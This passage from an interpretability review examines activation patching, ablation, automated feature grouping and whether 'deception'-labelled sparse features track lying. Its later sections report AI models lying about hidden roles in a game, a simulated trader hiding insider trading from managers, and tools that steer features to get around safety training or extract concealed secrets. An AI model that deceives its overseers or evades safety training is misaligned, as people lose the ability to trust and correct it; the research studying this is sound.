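A single label for a feature's effect may also be too simple. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* measured how the output of Gemma-2-2B changed when researchers removed the same feature in many different contexts. Few features changed the output in the same direction every time. Features tied to stable facts, such as a city's country, had more consistent effects than features that help with copying or following a rule. Varied effects make sense for copying features, because the right output depends on what the model has to copy in each prompt.

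The tokens that a component promotes don't show whether it helps or hinders the answer. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied how four chat models judge statements true or false. They looked for neurons and other directions whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. Many of the other components that promote or suppress these words had no effect on the verdict or worked against it.

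### An intervention can create its own route

Ignoring labels and relying on interventions can also lead to wrong conclusions. One common intervention, activation patching, copies part of a model's internal state from one prompt into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that even if the model's answer changes to match the first prompt, the copied part may not normally carry the relevant information.

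Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate the argument with an activation of three numbers, which is (2, 0, 1) on prompt A and (0, 0, 0) on prompt B. The later layers ignore the first number and add the other two, so the output is 1 on A and 0 on B. Only the third number accounts for this difference. The second could change the output, but it is dormant because it is 0 on both prompts.

Now suppose a researcher patches along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two numbers. The difference between the prompts along v is

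v · (2, 0, 1) = 2/√2 = √2

Adding √2 times v to the activation on B gives (1, 1, 0), and the output becomes 1, as it is on A, even though the third number is still 0. The patch turns part of a difference in the first number, which the later layers ignore, into a change in the second number, which they use.

| Copied from A into B | Activation on B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
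| first number | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| second number | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| first and second numbers | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| third number | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| component along v | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on the name-completion task described earlier. They trained a direction in an MLP layer so that patching it would reverse the information about which name came first. The patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 per cent, whereas copying the layer's entire activation increased that preference by 8 per cent. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the rest of the model, the patch's effect fell to 13.5 per cent. Most of the effect therefore came from combining this inactive part with a nearly dormant one.

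Patching doesn't always mislead in this way. Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Patching it reduced the preference by 140.7 per cent, so on average the model came to prefer the wrong name. The effect was still 127.5 per cent after they removed the ignored part, and further experiments supported the view that the model uses this direction.

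In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations would also meet it. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction between illusory and real directions is artificial in a toy network, since describing the same activations with different axes can make the illusory direction look like the real one. They argue that doing this in a real model would require mixing activations from different components.

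In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) make part of this dispute measurable by comparing each learned patch with copying the whole state at the same place. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the example above, patching along v changes the output by +1, patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 changes it by −1, and patching the third number changes it by +1. The total is +1, the same as copying the whole state. The patch along v has an effect only because it leaves out the part along (1, −1, 0)/√2, which would cancel it.

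Training for larger effects tends to find such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that learned patches often changed the output more than copying the whole state did. Training the patches to match the effect of the whole-state copy instead, with nothing else changed, removed most of the excess. They don't claim this settles whether the excess is an illusion, but it shows that a larger effect isn't necessarily better evidence.

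Sparse autoencoders should be less prone to the problem because they are trained to reconstruct activations accurately, rather than to produce large effects on an answer. But searching a dictionary for the features with the largest effects reintroduces some of the risk.

### Separating the edit from the reconstruction error

Interventions on sparse features have a further complication. The features only approximately reconstruct the model's activation, so replacing the original with an edited reconstruction changes two things at once. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that avoids this. If z contains the original feature strengths, z′ the edited ones, and D the features' directions, the new activation is

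h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

The edit adds only the change due to the features and leaves the reconstruction error in place. Suppose the original activation h is (10, 4) and its reconstruction is (9, 5), with one feature contributing (2, 0). Removing that feature from the reconstruction gives (7, 5). The error-preserving edit instead subtracts the feature's contribution from h, which gives (8, 4). If the researcher changes no feature strengths, the edit returns exactly the original activation.

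*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* handles the error differently, by comparing the ablated reconstruction with the intact one. The error is missing from both runs, so it doesn't count as part of the feature's effect. However, the comparison measures the effect in a model already running on a reconstructed activation.

Even with the error preserved, steering can push features to strengths or combinations that never occur in ordinary text. Preserving the error also wouldn't make the edit along v any less misleading, because the problem comes from its route rather than from the reconstruction.

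### When ablation seems to change nothing

Ablation can lead to the opposite mistake, where a component seems unimportant even though the model uses it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer could compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same kind of compensation for single attention heads on ordinary training text, though it was noisy and incomplete.

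In GPT-2 Small's name-completion circuit, for example, three attention heads help write the correct name, but ablating all three lowers the model's margin in favour of that name by only 0.28, from 2.57. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight backup heads make up for the loss. Ablating the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

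A backup can be as hard to identify as the component it replaces. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component while the rest of the model is intact. They therefore removed the three main heads and measured how much more each remaining head mattered. This measure ranked a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that examined only the intact model.

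Ahmad and colleagues explain compensation differently. In their view, many of the compensating components already counteract the main component in the intact model, rather than serving as backups. Ablating the main component removes what they were counteracting.

Ablation alone can't distinguish the two accounts. Suppose the "Texas" features add 3 points to the score for "Austin". A counterweight would subtract two-thirds of whatever they add, while a backup would add 2 points only once they are completely off. In both cases, ablating the features would lower the score by 1 point.

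| "Texas" features | Score with a counterweight | Score with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| full strength | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 |
| half strength | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | 1.5 |
| off | 0 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

Ablating the features lowers the score by 1 point in both cases, although they contribute 3 points. Halving their strength distinguishes the two cases, because the score then falls by 0.5 points with the counterweight and by 1.5 points with the backup.

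Ahmad and colleagues ran a version of this test by changing the main neurons' signal in steps. Of the 81 downstream components they tested, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2 Small's name-completion circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test also behaved as counterweights. These results are good evidence against a simple on-off switch in those components, but they don't rule out backups elsewhere. The experiments used heads and neurons, but an ablated sparse feature feeds into the same kinds of later components, which could hide its importance in the same way.

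### What a label and a successful intervention establish together

Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento", as we would expect from the labels. Together, the labels and this result are good evidence that the features carry information about the state, in a form that later layers can use to name its capital.

The intervention doesn't establish that Haiku used this information to answer the original question, because it pushed the "Texas" features below zero, which never happens in normal operation, and the graph also has a direct route from "Dallas" to "say Austin". An error-preserving ablation of the "Texas" features would help. If "Austin" became less likely, the features probably contributed to the original answer. If nothing changed, the direct route or some other component might have compensated.

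Even if an ablation succeeded, the features might normally favour "Austin" through a simple association between the two words, and lead to "Sacramento" through a different route that only the intervention activates. To show that recalling the state is a stage in the original computation, researchers would need evidence that both effects pass through the same later features.

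## What happens when a language model sorts features into stages by their labels?

A stage is usually a group of features. In the hand-annotated graphs, people grouped features using their connections and promoted tokens as well as their text excerpts. Patel and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5 mini, do the grouping. They gave it only each feature's label, the prompt, and Gemma-2-2B's three most likely next tokens. It didn't have the features' layers, the token positions where they are active, or the edges between them, so the groups depend almost entirely on the labels.

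### Three passes over a list of labels

After labelling each feature from its five excerpts and promoted tokens, GPT-5 mini makes three passes over the labels:

1. It reads the labels of the 50 features with the most influence on the output, and proposes and names groups. It can leave any feature ungrouped.
2. It takes the remaining features in batches of 50. Each one joins an existing group, stays ungrouped or, rarely, starts a new group.
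3. It reviews the result, renames unclear groups, moves misplaced features, merges groups that mean the same thing and drops irrelevant ones.

The pipeline leaves much of the graph ungrouped. On graphs with about 585 features, it put an average of 208 into about eight groups. On the more heavily pruned graphs for questions about capitals, it grouped 27 of 45 features.

The instructions include some sensible safeguards. The annotator must take group names from the members' labels and may use the prompt only to disambiguate those labels. It can call a group "say Austin" only if the members' labels already use "say", and it must keep features that promote a word separate from features that represent it. It should also leave a feature ungrouped if no group clearly fits.

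Other instructions encourage a neat story. The stated goal is a cohesive graph that brings out the prompt's main meaning. In the last pass, the model must drop groups unrelated to the prompt's reasoning chain, and one reason to keep a group is that it is "an intermediate reasoning step". The prompt and the answer "Austin" readily suggest what that step should be. The rule does keep some groups outside the chain, such as rival answers and neighbouring states.

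Some active features respond to the wrong sense of a word. On the Dallas prompt, for example, one is labeled "capital (economics)". The instructions require the annotator to put such features in a group with a name like "capital (general)" and to avoid names from fields that the prompt isn't about. This makes the graph easier to read, but it hides that a feature labeled as economics was active on a geography question. A reader who knew that might question how well the other labels describe what their features do on this prompt.

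Groups based on grammar, sentence patterns or the shape of a token are also usually removed. If Gemma's answer depended partly on recognising a familiar sentence pattern, the finished graph would probably not show that.

Patel and colleagues tried leaving out the last pass, which lowered the scores by about one percentage point. They don't report a run in which the annotator couldn't see the prompt and the predicted answers. Comparing such a run with the original would show how much of the grouping comes from the labels alone.

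### Human and automatic groups on two tests

Patel and colleagues compared their groups with human ones on the 15 Gemma graphs that Hanna and colleagues had released with annotations. The prompts include "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and "Mexico:peso :: US:". For every group, human or automatic, GPT-5 mini labelled the members and then condensed those labels into one description. A judge used the description in two tests:

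- In the label test, the judge sees ten feature labels and picks the one that belongs to the group.
- In the text test, the judge sees ten excerpts and picks the five that activate members of the group.

The wrong options come from ungrouped features in the same graph. Guessing would score 10 per cent on the label test and 50 per cent on the text test, so the raw scores are hard to compare. The last two columns below rescale them so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 100.

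| Groups | Label test | Text test | Label test, rescaled | Text test, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 63 | 64 |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 79 | 63 |
| Pipeline, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 81 | 64 |
| Pipeline, whole graph | 93.4% | 83.2% | 93 | 66 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | 13 | 9 |

After rescaling, the human groups did about equally well on both tests, while the automatic groups did much better on labels than on text. Across all versions of the pipeline, including those without the last pass, the text scores ranged from 80.6 to 84.2 per cent, close to the human groups' 81.8. When Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 served as judges, the human groups were slightly ahead on text, but the automatic groups still led by about 27 points on labels.

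Circular scoring would produce this pattern, because the label test checks for the same similarity that the pipeline used to form the groups. People also used other evidence, so their groups can contain features whose labels look out of place. For example, a judge working from labels might not pick the Texas landmarks feature as a member of the Haiku graph's "say Austin" group.

Patel and colleagues instead take the two scores together as evidence that the automatic groups are at least as interpretable as the human ones. The text test supports a more modest version of that claim, since the automatic groups match the human ones there and score far above random groups.

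The gap has at least two other possible explanations. One is that GPT-5 mini does sort features more consistently than people, but the text test is not sensitive enough to detect it. Even a single feature's own label scores only 85.4 per cent on a similar test, so a group at 82 or 83 per cent may have little room to improve.

The other explanation is that the human groups faced harder wrong options. People grouped only about 34 features per graph and probably left many related ones ungrouped, so a judge looking for a member of the "basketball" group could see another basketball feature among the wrong answers. The pipeline's results fit this explanation. Its label score stayed between 80 and 84 per cent when it sorted the top 50 to 200 features, then jumped to 93 per cent when it sorted the whole graph and left fewer related features ungrouped. But this can't easily explain why the version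 with 50 features beat the human groups by 14 points, because it grouped even fewer features than people did.

A fairer label test would give every method the same wrong options and have a different model write new labels, using excerpts the annotator hadn't used. If the pipeline kept its lead, its groups would probably be better in some way that the text test misses. If the lead mostly disappeared, it probably came from the wording of the original labels.

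### A middle step in 97 of 100 prompts

The pipeline found the expected middle step in 97 of 100 prompts like the Dallas one. That step is a US state in half of the prompts and a country in the other half, as in "The capital of the country containing Munich is". Software searched the group names for the expected state or country. The researchers then removed false matches by hand and recovered missed ones, such as "Portuguese" for "Portugal".

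The annotator does this task well. On nearly all of these prompts, Gemma has influential features labelled with the intermediate place, and GPT-5 mini can pick them out of a list at little cost.

The steering results add some causal support. Switching the groups off or doubling them moved the probability of the correct answer in the expected direction, both for prompts Gemma had answered correctly and for ones it had got wrong. The groups evidently affect the answer, but finding one doesn't show that Gemma completed the two-step lookup, because the groups were also present when it answered wrongly.

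Patel and colleagues don't report results for steering random groups of the same size. Birardi and Paulo ran a similar control on Gemma-2-2B with a different set of transcoders, comparing labelled groups with random features matched for number and layer. In three of their four subject areas, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did. A fall in the correct answer's probability is therefore weak evidence that a group has the right name.

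Redirecting the answer was a much better test. Birardi and Paulo tried to change the answers for 49 other states to "Austin". They succeeded for 40 states with automatic groups, for 38 when the Texas features came from the human annotation, and for none with random features. Their automatic groups are based on how features respond to specially written prompts, so the result doesn't directly validate groups made from labels, but it makes it more plausible that features associated with a state and its capital carry usable information about them. For the same reason that redirection was a better test, the rise that Patel and colleagues saw when they doubled a group's activations is probably better evidence than the fall when they switched it off.

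Patel and colleagues scored only prompts with a middle step, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare with the 97 per cent. An annotator that named the state whenever a prompt mentioned a city would score just as well.

Three inexpensive controls would help:

- Remove every feature with a Texas-related label from the list and run the annotator again. If it still reports a "Texas" group, the name came from the prompt or from its own knowledge.
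- Use prompts that mention Dallas but don't require the state, such as "The football team based in Dallas is called the". If a "Texas" group appears just as often, its presence on the original prompt says little about whether Gemma looked up a capital.
- Give the annotator the labels from the Dallas graph but tell it that the prompt was about Munich. A "Germany" group would show that it was relying on the prompt, and a missing "Texas" group would show that it discards features that don't fit the expected chain.

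One of the paper's other comparisons comes close to the first control. Patel and colleagues ran the same pipeline on Gemma's raw MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. It grouped only 22 per cent of the neurons, compared with 60 per cent of the features. When the question was about the capital of the state containing Burlington, the transcoder graph had a "Vermont" group but the neuron graph didn't, even though GPT-5 mini had the question in both cases. So the annotator doesn't always fill in a missing step. This is a single illustrated case, so it doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

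The Burlington case also shows a problem with treating a named group as a stage. Both graphs show Gemma answering the same question, but the "Vermont" group appeared only in the one built from transcoder features. It may be missing from the neuron graph because the neurons spread the information too thinly for labels to capture. Whatever the reason, the presence of a group depends partly on the units the researchers choose.

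### Coherent groups that miss the computation

Patel and colleagues report a clear failure of their pipeline on arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers along two parallel routes, one that estimates the sum and another that computes its last digit exactly. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on Gemma with about 200 addition prompts to see whether it would find anything similar.

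A language model sorted the resulting 1,885 groups by name. About 65 per cent were named for something visible in the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign, and 29 per cent for saying a number. Only 12 groups, or 0.6 per cent, were named for an arithmetic mechanism. For 60 + 90, one group was called "year digits" and another was described as the plus sign in the sense of "at least".

On 20 of the graphs, these groups still scored 87 per cent on the label test and 70 per cent on the text test. The label score is about 20 points higher than the human groups got on the 15 reference graphs, although the prompts are different. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure. Their arithmetic result is the best evidence for this, because a reader could learn almost nothing about how Gemma adds from groups that easily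 passed the label test.

The annotator may not be the only cause of the failure. The two routes come from a study of a much larger model, and Gemma may add numbers differently. The grouping instructions also discourage names for relations and structural patterns, which might have ruled out some useful descriptions.

The arithmetic result also counts against the idea that GPT-5 mini writes its own solution into the graph. It can add, and it was given both the sum and Gemma's predictions. If it filled gaps with its own knowledge, groups about carrying or adding the last digits should have been common. It seems to have followed the labels, as instructed. On the capitals prompts, the labels already mention Texas or Vermont, so following them produces a graph that looks like a chain of reasoning. The main risk may therefore come earlier, when a reader takes the label "Texas" as a description of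 what a feature does.

That risk grows when another language model uses the group names to decide which graphs are interesting. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for unfinished sentences from Wikipedia. GPT-5.4 then rated each graph for signs of hidden steps, competing answers and other unusual structure. Its instructions included the implicit "Texas" between Dallas and Austin as an example of what to look for. The researchers reviewed ten of the graphs and presented two.

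In one example, the text is "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", and Gemma predicts "Fork". Several feature groups concern rivers, although the text never mentions water. When the researchers let Gemma continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", and they suggest that it was planning ahead. But many rivers have a "North Fork", so the features could be responding to that association without representing a plan for the later words. The annotated graph is a reasonable way to find such a case, and steering the river features would be a natural next step.

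### Agents that run experiments before grouping

Better evidence about each component should give a language model better descriptions to group. Haklay and colleagues tested this with attention heads. Their Claude agent can look up which tokens a head attends to and which words its output promotes. It can also replace the head's output with that head's output on another prompt and measure the effect. The agent averaged 14 tool calls per component, over four or five rounds of proposing explanations and designing new tests.

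The grouping step discards most of that flexibility. Claude receives each component's final description and a summary of the evidence, then sorts the components without running more experiments. If two heads have similar descriptions but different effects, this step would not reveal it. But the descriptions do draw on causal tests, unlike labels based on text excerpts.

A simpler system, in which Claude answered in one pass from a fixed set of results, matched the published studies about as well as the agent did. Either the agent's extra experiments added little, or comparing final answers with published ones is a poor way to measure what those experiments added.

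Claude's knowledge of the literature makes the comparison harder to interpret. It could describe much of the name-completion circuit from memory, and from a single example it could guess roughly how another circuit tracks what is in each of several boxes. One of its descriptions in the one-pass system used the term "name mover", which comes from the original study of name completion.

The experiment with shuffled results suggested that memory isn't the whole explanation, but this evidence may be weak. Accuracy held fairly steady until shuffled data made up more than 70 per cent of the results, but a strong pattern can survive a lot of shuffling. Suppose a head gives 87 per cent of its attention to the right name. In a mixture with 70 per cent shuffled data, the right name would keep 26 percentage points, and 61 would move to a random token. If the random token changes from prompt to prompt,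 the right name could still stand out over ten prompts.

Published descriptions aren't always a reliable standard either. An earlier study called one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent didn't consistently find that behaviour. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary text examples, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of them. The name may fairly describe what the head does on the original task, but it is misleading as a general description.

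In a larger example, the published analysis of the box-tracking circuit puts 40 heads in a group called "value fetchers", which supposedly find the object in the box being asked about and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples. Only 12 attended most strongly to the correct object in more than half of the examples. One did so 90 per cent of the time and another only 2 per cent. The original researchers had used experiments to find the group, but the heads they put under one name still behave in widely different ways.

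### Testing groups by swapping weights

Haklay and colleagues also devised a check that doesn't use descriptions. If two attention heads do the same job, giving one head the other's weights should barely change the model's output. They swap two sets of weights separately. The KQ weights determine which tokens a head attends to, and the OV weights determine what information it passes on. The distance between two heads is the average effect of the two swaps:

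distance = ½ × (change from swapping KQ + change from swapping OV)

Each change is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the swap, which is 0 when they are identical. The researchers averaged over 40 prompts for each task. They then calculated a silhouette score, which measures whether heads are closer to their own group than to other groups:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

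Here a is a head's average distance from the other heads in its group, and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.3, the score is 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the average over all heads.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average run | One-pass system, average run |
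|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Name completion, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Contents of boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The groups made from descriptions scored higher than random groups on every task, so the descriptions contain information about what the heads do. They usually scored lower than the published groups, and their average scores were mostly close to zero. On the box-tracking task, the typical head was closer to some other group than to the one Claude put it in.

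Some individual runs did better. The agent's best run beat the published groups on three of the five tasks, scoring 0.30 against 0.16 on acronyms. Haklay and colleagues suggest using the measure to choose among runs, which seems sensible. But the winning score will partly reflect luck, so estimating how good the chosen run is needs new prompts.

The measure has other limitations. Two heads that barely affect the output will look interchangeable even if they do different things, while heads that do the same job in different layers may look different because they are adapted to different inputs. Swapping also tests only which heads belong together, so a group of interchangeable heads could still have the wrong label. And since sparse features have no attention patterns, the method would need substantial changes to work on attribution graphs.

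### Judging the system by what it can do

Another way to avoid grading a system on its own descriptions is to give it a task whose answer doesn't depend on them. In *Circuit Oracle*, Tan, Kabir and colleagues (2026) built a team of language-model agents that follow connections through a model's attribution graph to answer questions about the model, such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features. The agents can also steer transcoder features to test hypotheses.

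Tan and colleagues evaluated the system on three tasks: detecting spurious features, extracting a secret from models trained to conceal it, and using interventions to get around a model's safety training. It matched or beat specialised methods that didn't use the graph. These results are more persuasive than a high label score because a plausible but wrong explanation should be less likely to help extract the secret or change the model's behaviour. They still don't show that every stage in the explanation is right, because an agent could find a secret word from one informative feature and be wrong about how the model uses it.

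A success might also have nothing to do with the graph. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to separate what an interpretability tool contributes from what an agent could learn by watching or questioning the model. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules. Each prompt listed ten facts, and the rule depended on one to four of them. GPT-5.1 received ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and proposed a rule. GPT-4.1 used that rule to predict the model's other decisions.

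For models that hadn't learned to explain themselves, the predictions were 75.0 per cent accurate without any tool, 74.9 per cent with labelled sparse features and 73.3 per cent with circuit tracing. Neither tool made a meaningful difference. Gradient-based methods, which estimate how much each part of the input affects the decision, reached 77.9 and 79.7 per cent. When models had learned to explain their rules truthfully, asking them was the most accurate method, at 81.8 per cent.

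Zhong and colleagues also examined why the labelled features didn't help. For each fact in the prompt, they added up the activations of features whose labels mentioned it. The totals depended more on which fact it was than on whether the rule used it. Scores based on sparse features did no better than guessing at separating the facts that mattered from those that didn't, while the gradient-based scores separated them well. A feature labelled "car colour" may be strongly active because the prompt mentions a colour, even if the colour has no effect on the decision. The "Texas" features could be active at "Dallas" for a similar reason.

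These results are compatible with those of Tan and colleagues. The *Pando* agent received fixed output for ten examples and couldn't follow up on it, whereas the *Circuit Oracle* agents could explore the graph and steer features. The *Pando* rules are also artificial. Its feature dictionaries came from Gemma models that hadn't learned those rules, so they may have lacked good features for the new computations.

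## When have labels led causal conclusions astray?

A label such as "deception" is more ambiguous than one such as "Texas", which names something a text can mention, because a text can be about deception without being deceptive, and a lie need not mention lying. Several studies have used features with labels like "deception" to explain or control what a model does. In most of them, the measurements are more reliable than the conclusions that depend on the labels.

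### "Deception" features that were inactive during lies

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether features labeled as related to deception are active when a model lies. They adapted Secret Hitler, a party game with hidden roles. The model receives an invented transcript of the first rounds, in which it is secretly the leader of the Fascists. Two other players then ask it directly which side it is on. An honest answer would probably lose the game. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, and the prompt tells the model to play "ruthlessly to win". All 38 models in the study lied at least once.

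For a Gemma 2 model, the researchers searched Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of sparse autoencoders, for features whose labels mentioned deception, dishonesty or similar ideas. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature about secrecy was reliably active. The result was similar on selected transcripts from an earlier study in which a simulated stock trader hides its insider trading from its managers.

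A lie detector that treated these features' inactivity as a sign of honesty would have missed most of the lies in the game. The labels may still accurately describe what activates the features. If the label "deception and betrayal" came from stories in which people betray each other, there is little reason to expect the feature to be active on "I am a Liberal". Running the features on such stories would help distinguish labels that describe only a topic from labels that are wrong.

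DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop the lies by steering Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* describes the dictionary of features that the interpretability company Goodfire trained and labelled for this model. The researchers picked more than 100 features with labels about deception, dishonesty, identity, scheming and related subjects. They used a version of the game about snails and slugs to avoid politics. With the deception features at their lowest setting, the model, which was secretly the leader of the Slugs, still claimed to be a Snail. Setting the features to their maximum didn't stop the lies either. The same kind of steering on a banana feature did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

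They found three exceptions:

- Suppressing three features together occasionally prevented the lie, but the text became barely coherent.
- Maximising a feature labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies.
- Maximising "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't.

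The second exception is the oddest because the feature's label does not suggest a control on honesty. The third gives some support to a deception label, though the label refers to people being deceived rather than deceiving others.

DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They had no budget for computing, ran only a few trials on most models, and lost some records when a hosting service closed. Steering may also have failed to stop the lies for several reasons. Other features may carry the same information, or it may be outside the one layer that the dictionary covers. The researchers suggest that features for lying may be so entangled with playing the game that suppressing them breaks both. Llama 3.3 70B can also recover from steering. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* found that this model sometimes stops mid-answer, writes something like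 "wait, that's not right", and returns to its original task while the steering is still on.

The steering result is therefore good evidence that the researchers did not find a usable way to control lying by using these labels, but much weaker evidence that the dictionary contains no features that matter for lying.

A feature can also be active at the right times without giving control over the model's behavior. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, the best single feature separated names a model had learned about from names it hadn't with a score of 0.814, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Steering that feature alone had no effect on how well the model's refusals matched what it had learned.

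### Do unlabelled features work better?

In the second half of their study, DeLeeuw and colleagues did not use the feature labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts that offered a chance to trade on inside information, and sorted the answers into executed trades, trades the model found but didn't execute, and refusals. They then compared average feature activations for the executed trades and the refusals, and drew maps that place examples with similar activations close together. The two groups formed visibly separate clusters with dictionaries for both an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the 70-billion-parameter model.

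DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that unlabelled activations contain a signal that labels miss. But the two halves of the study measure different behaviour, so the contrast is less direct than it sounds. In the trading task, an answer counts as "deceptive" if it executes the trade, which is misconduct but not a lie. The features that best separated the groups in the smaller model had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns". Such features could separate a trade from a refusal without carrying any information about honesty.

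The heat maps in the paper also call for caution, because the researchers selected the features that differed most between the groups and then displayed those differences. With 65,000 features and only 149 prompts, this method would show some contrast even in random numbers, as it did in the brain-imaging demonstration by Kriegeskorte and colleagues. The cluster maps don't have this problem, but the paper reports no accuracy on new prompts. That leaves a plausible signal for compliance in one setting. Researchers would need to test labelled and unlabelled features on the same lies to find out whether labels were the obstacle.

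### "Deception" features and claims of consciousness

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) drew a much larger conclusion from steering the same model with Goodfire's features. They told Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focusing and to keep feeding its output back into its input. They then asked it to answer, as honestly as possible, whether it was subjectively conscious in that moment.

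In each trial, the researchers steered two to four features, chosen at random from a set with labels about deception and role-play. The model said it was conscious in 96 per cent of 50 trials when they suppressed the features, and in 16 per cent when they amplified them. Six of the features also had this effect when steered one at a time.

The interpretation of this large effect is that the model's usual denials of experience may be the role-play, since they become rarer when deception is suppressed. Berg and colleagues don't claim that the model is conscious, but they suggest that the features track "representational honesty". This inference depends on the labels. If the same features had been labeled as punctuation features, the percentages would be identical, but nobody would have inferred anything about honesty.

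Berg and colleagues recognised that they needed evidence beyond the labels, and ran three checks:

- They steered the same features on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to attract common misconceptions. The model answered truthfully 44 per cent of the time with the features pushed down and 20 per cent with them pushed up. The difference went the same way in 28 of 29 categories.
- They tried prompts for violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm content. If pushing the features down simply weakened the model's safety training, it should have produced more of this content. It didn't. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average ratings with the features pushed down were between 1.00 and 1.35.
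- They repeated the question about consciousness after three other openings, such as an essay on Roman history. The model never claimed to be conscious, whichever way they steered.

The TruthfulQA result supports a reading related to truth, because no one would have predicted it from a label about punctuation. The second check is evidence against a general loosening of trained refusals, although the researchers note that it can't rule out a partial loosening. The third makes it unlikely that the steering just made the model say "yes" more often.

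However, the TruthfulQA comparison is between suppression and amplification, so the gap could come from suppression making the model more truthful than usual, amplification making it less truthful, or both. Amplification could lower the score simply by disrupting the model. Steering unrelated features at the same strengths would show how much of either effect is specific to features about deception, but Berg and colleagues report no such test.

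Their sample answers suggest that the features may instead bring the topic of pretence into the text, and that a model writing about pretence then denies having real experience. With the features pushed up, one denial was "I am a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness", and another called the model's own words a fabrication. The same push towards fakery might also produce more false answers on TruthfulQA. If so, the denials would be no more dishonest than the claims of experience. This explanation and the one about honesty both fit the reported numbers, and nobody has tested them against each other.

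Both studies also steered the feature labeled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". In the study by Berg and colleagues, suppressing it made Llama claim to be conscious. In the snails and slugs game, the model lied about its role whether DeLeeuw and colleagues set the feature to its minimum or its maximum. If suppressing the feature made the model more honest in general, it should have lied less often. The comparison isn't exact, because the steering strengths differed and the game's prompt rewarded lying, but the result still makes a general effect on honesty harder to defend.

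Less careful summaries omit the distinction. Live Science's headline, *Switching off AI's ability to lie makes it more likely to claim it's conscious*, describes the ability as switched off, but the game suggests it is still there after suppression. A summary by AE Studio, where Berg and colleagues work, refers to "deception- and roleplay-related circuits", although the experiment steered individual features and didn't trace connections between them.

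The evidence still supports the conclusion that these features strongly affect whether Llama 3.3 70B claims to have experiences after this particular prompt. The obvious next step would be to repeat the experiment with an unrelated set of features, but this has become harder because Goodfire has deprecated its demo and API, according to a February 2026 notice on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. DeLeeuw and colleagues also used a downloadable copy of the dictionary for the 70B model, but that copy has no labels.

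### A control with unrelated features

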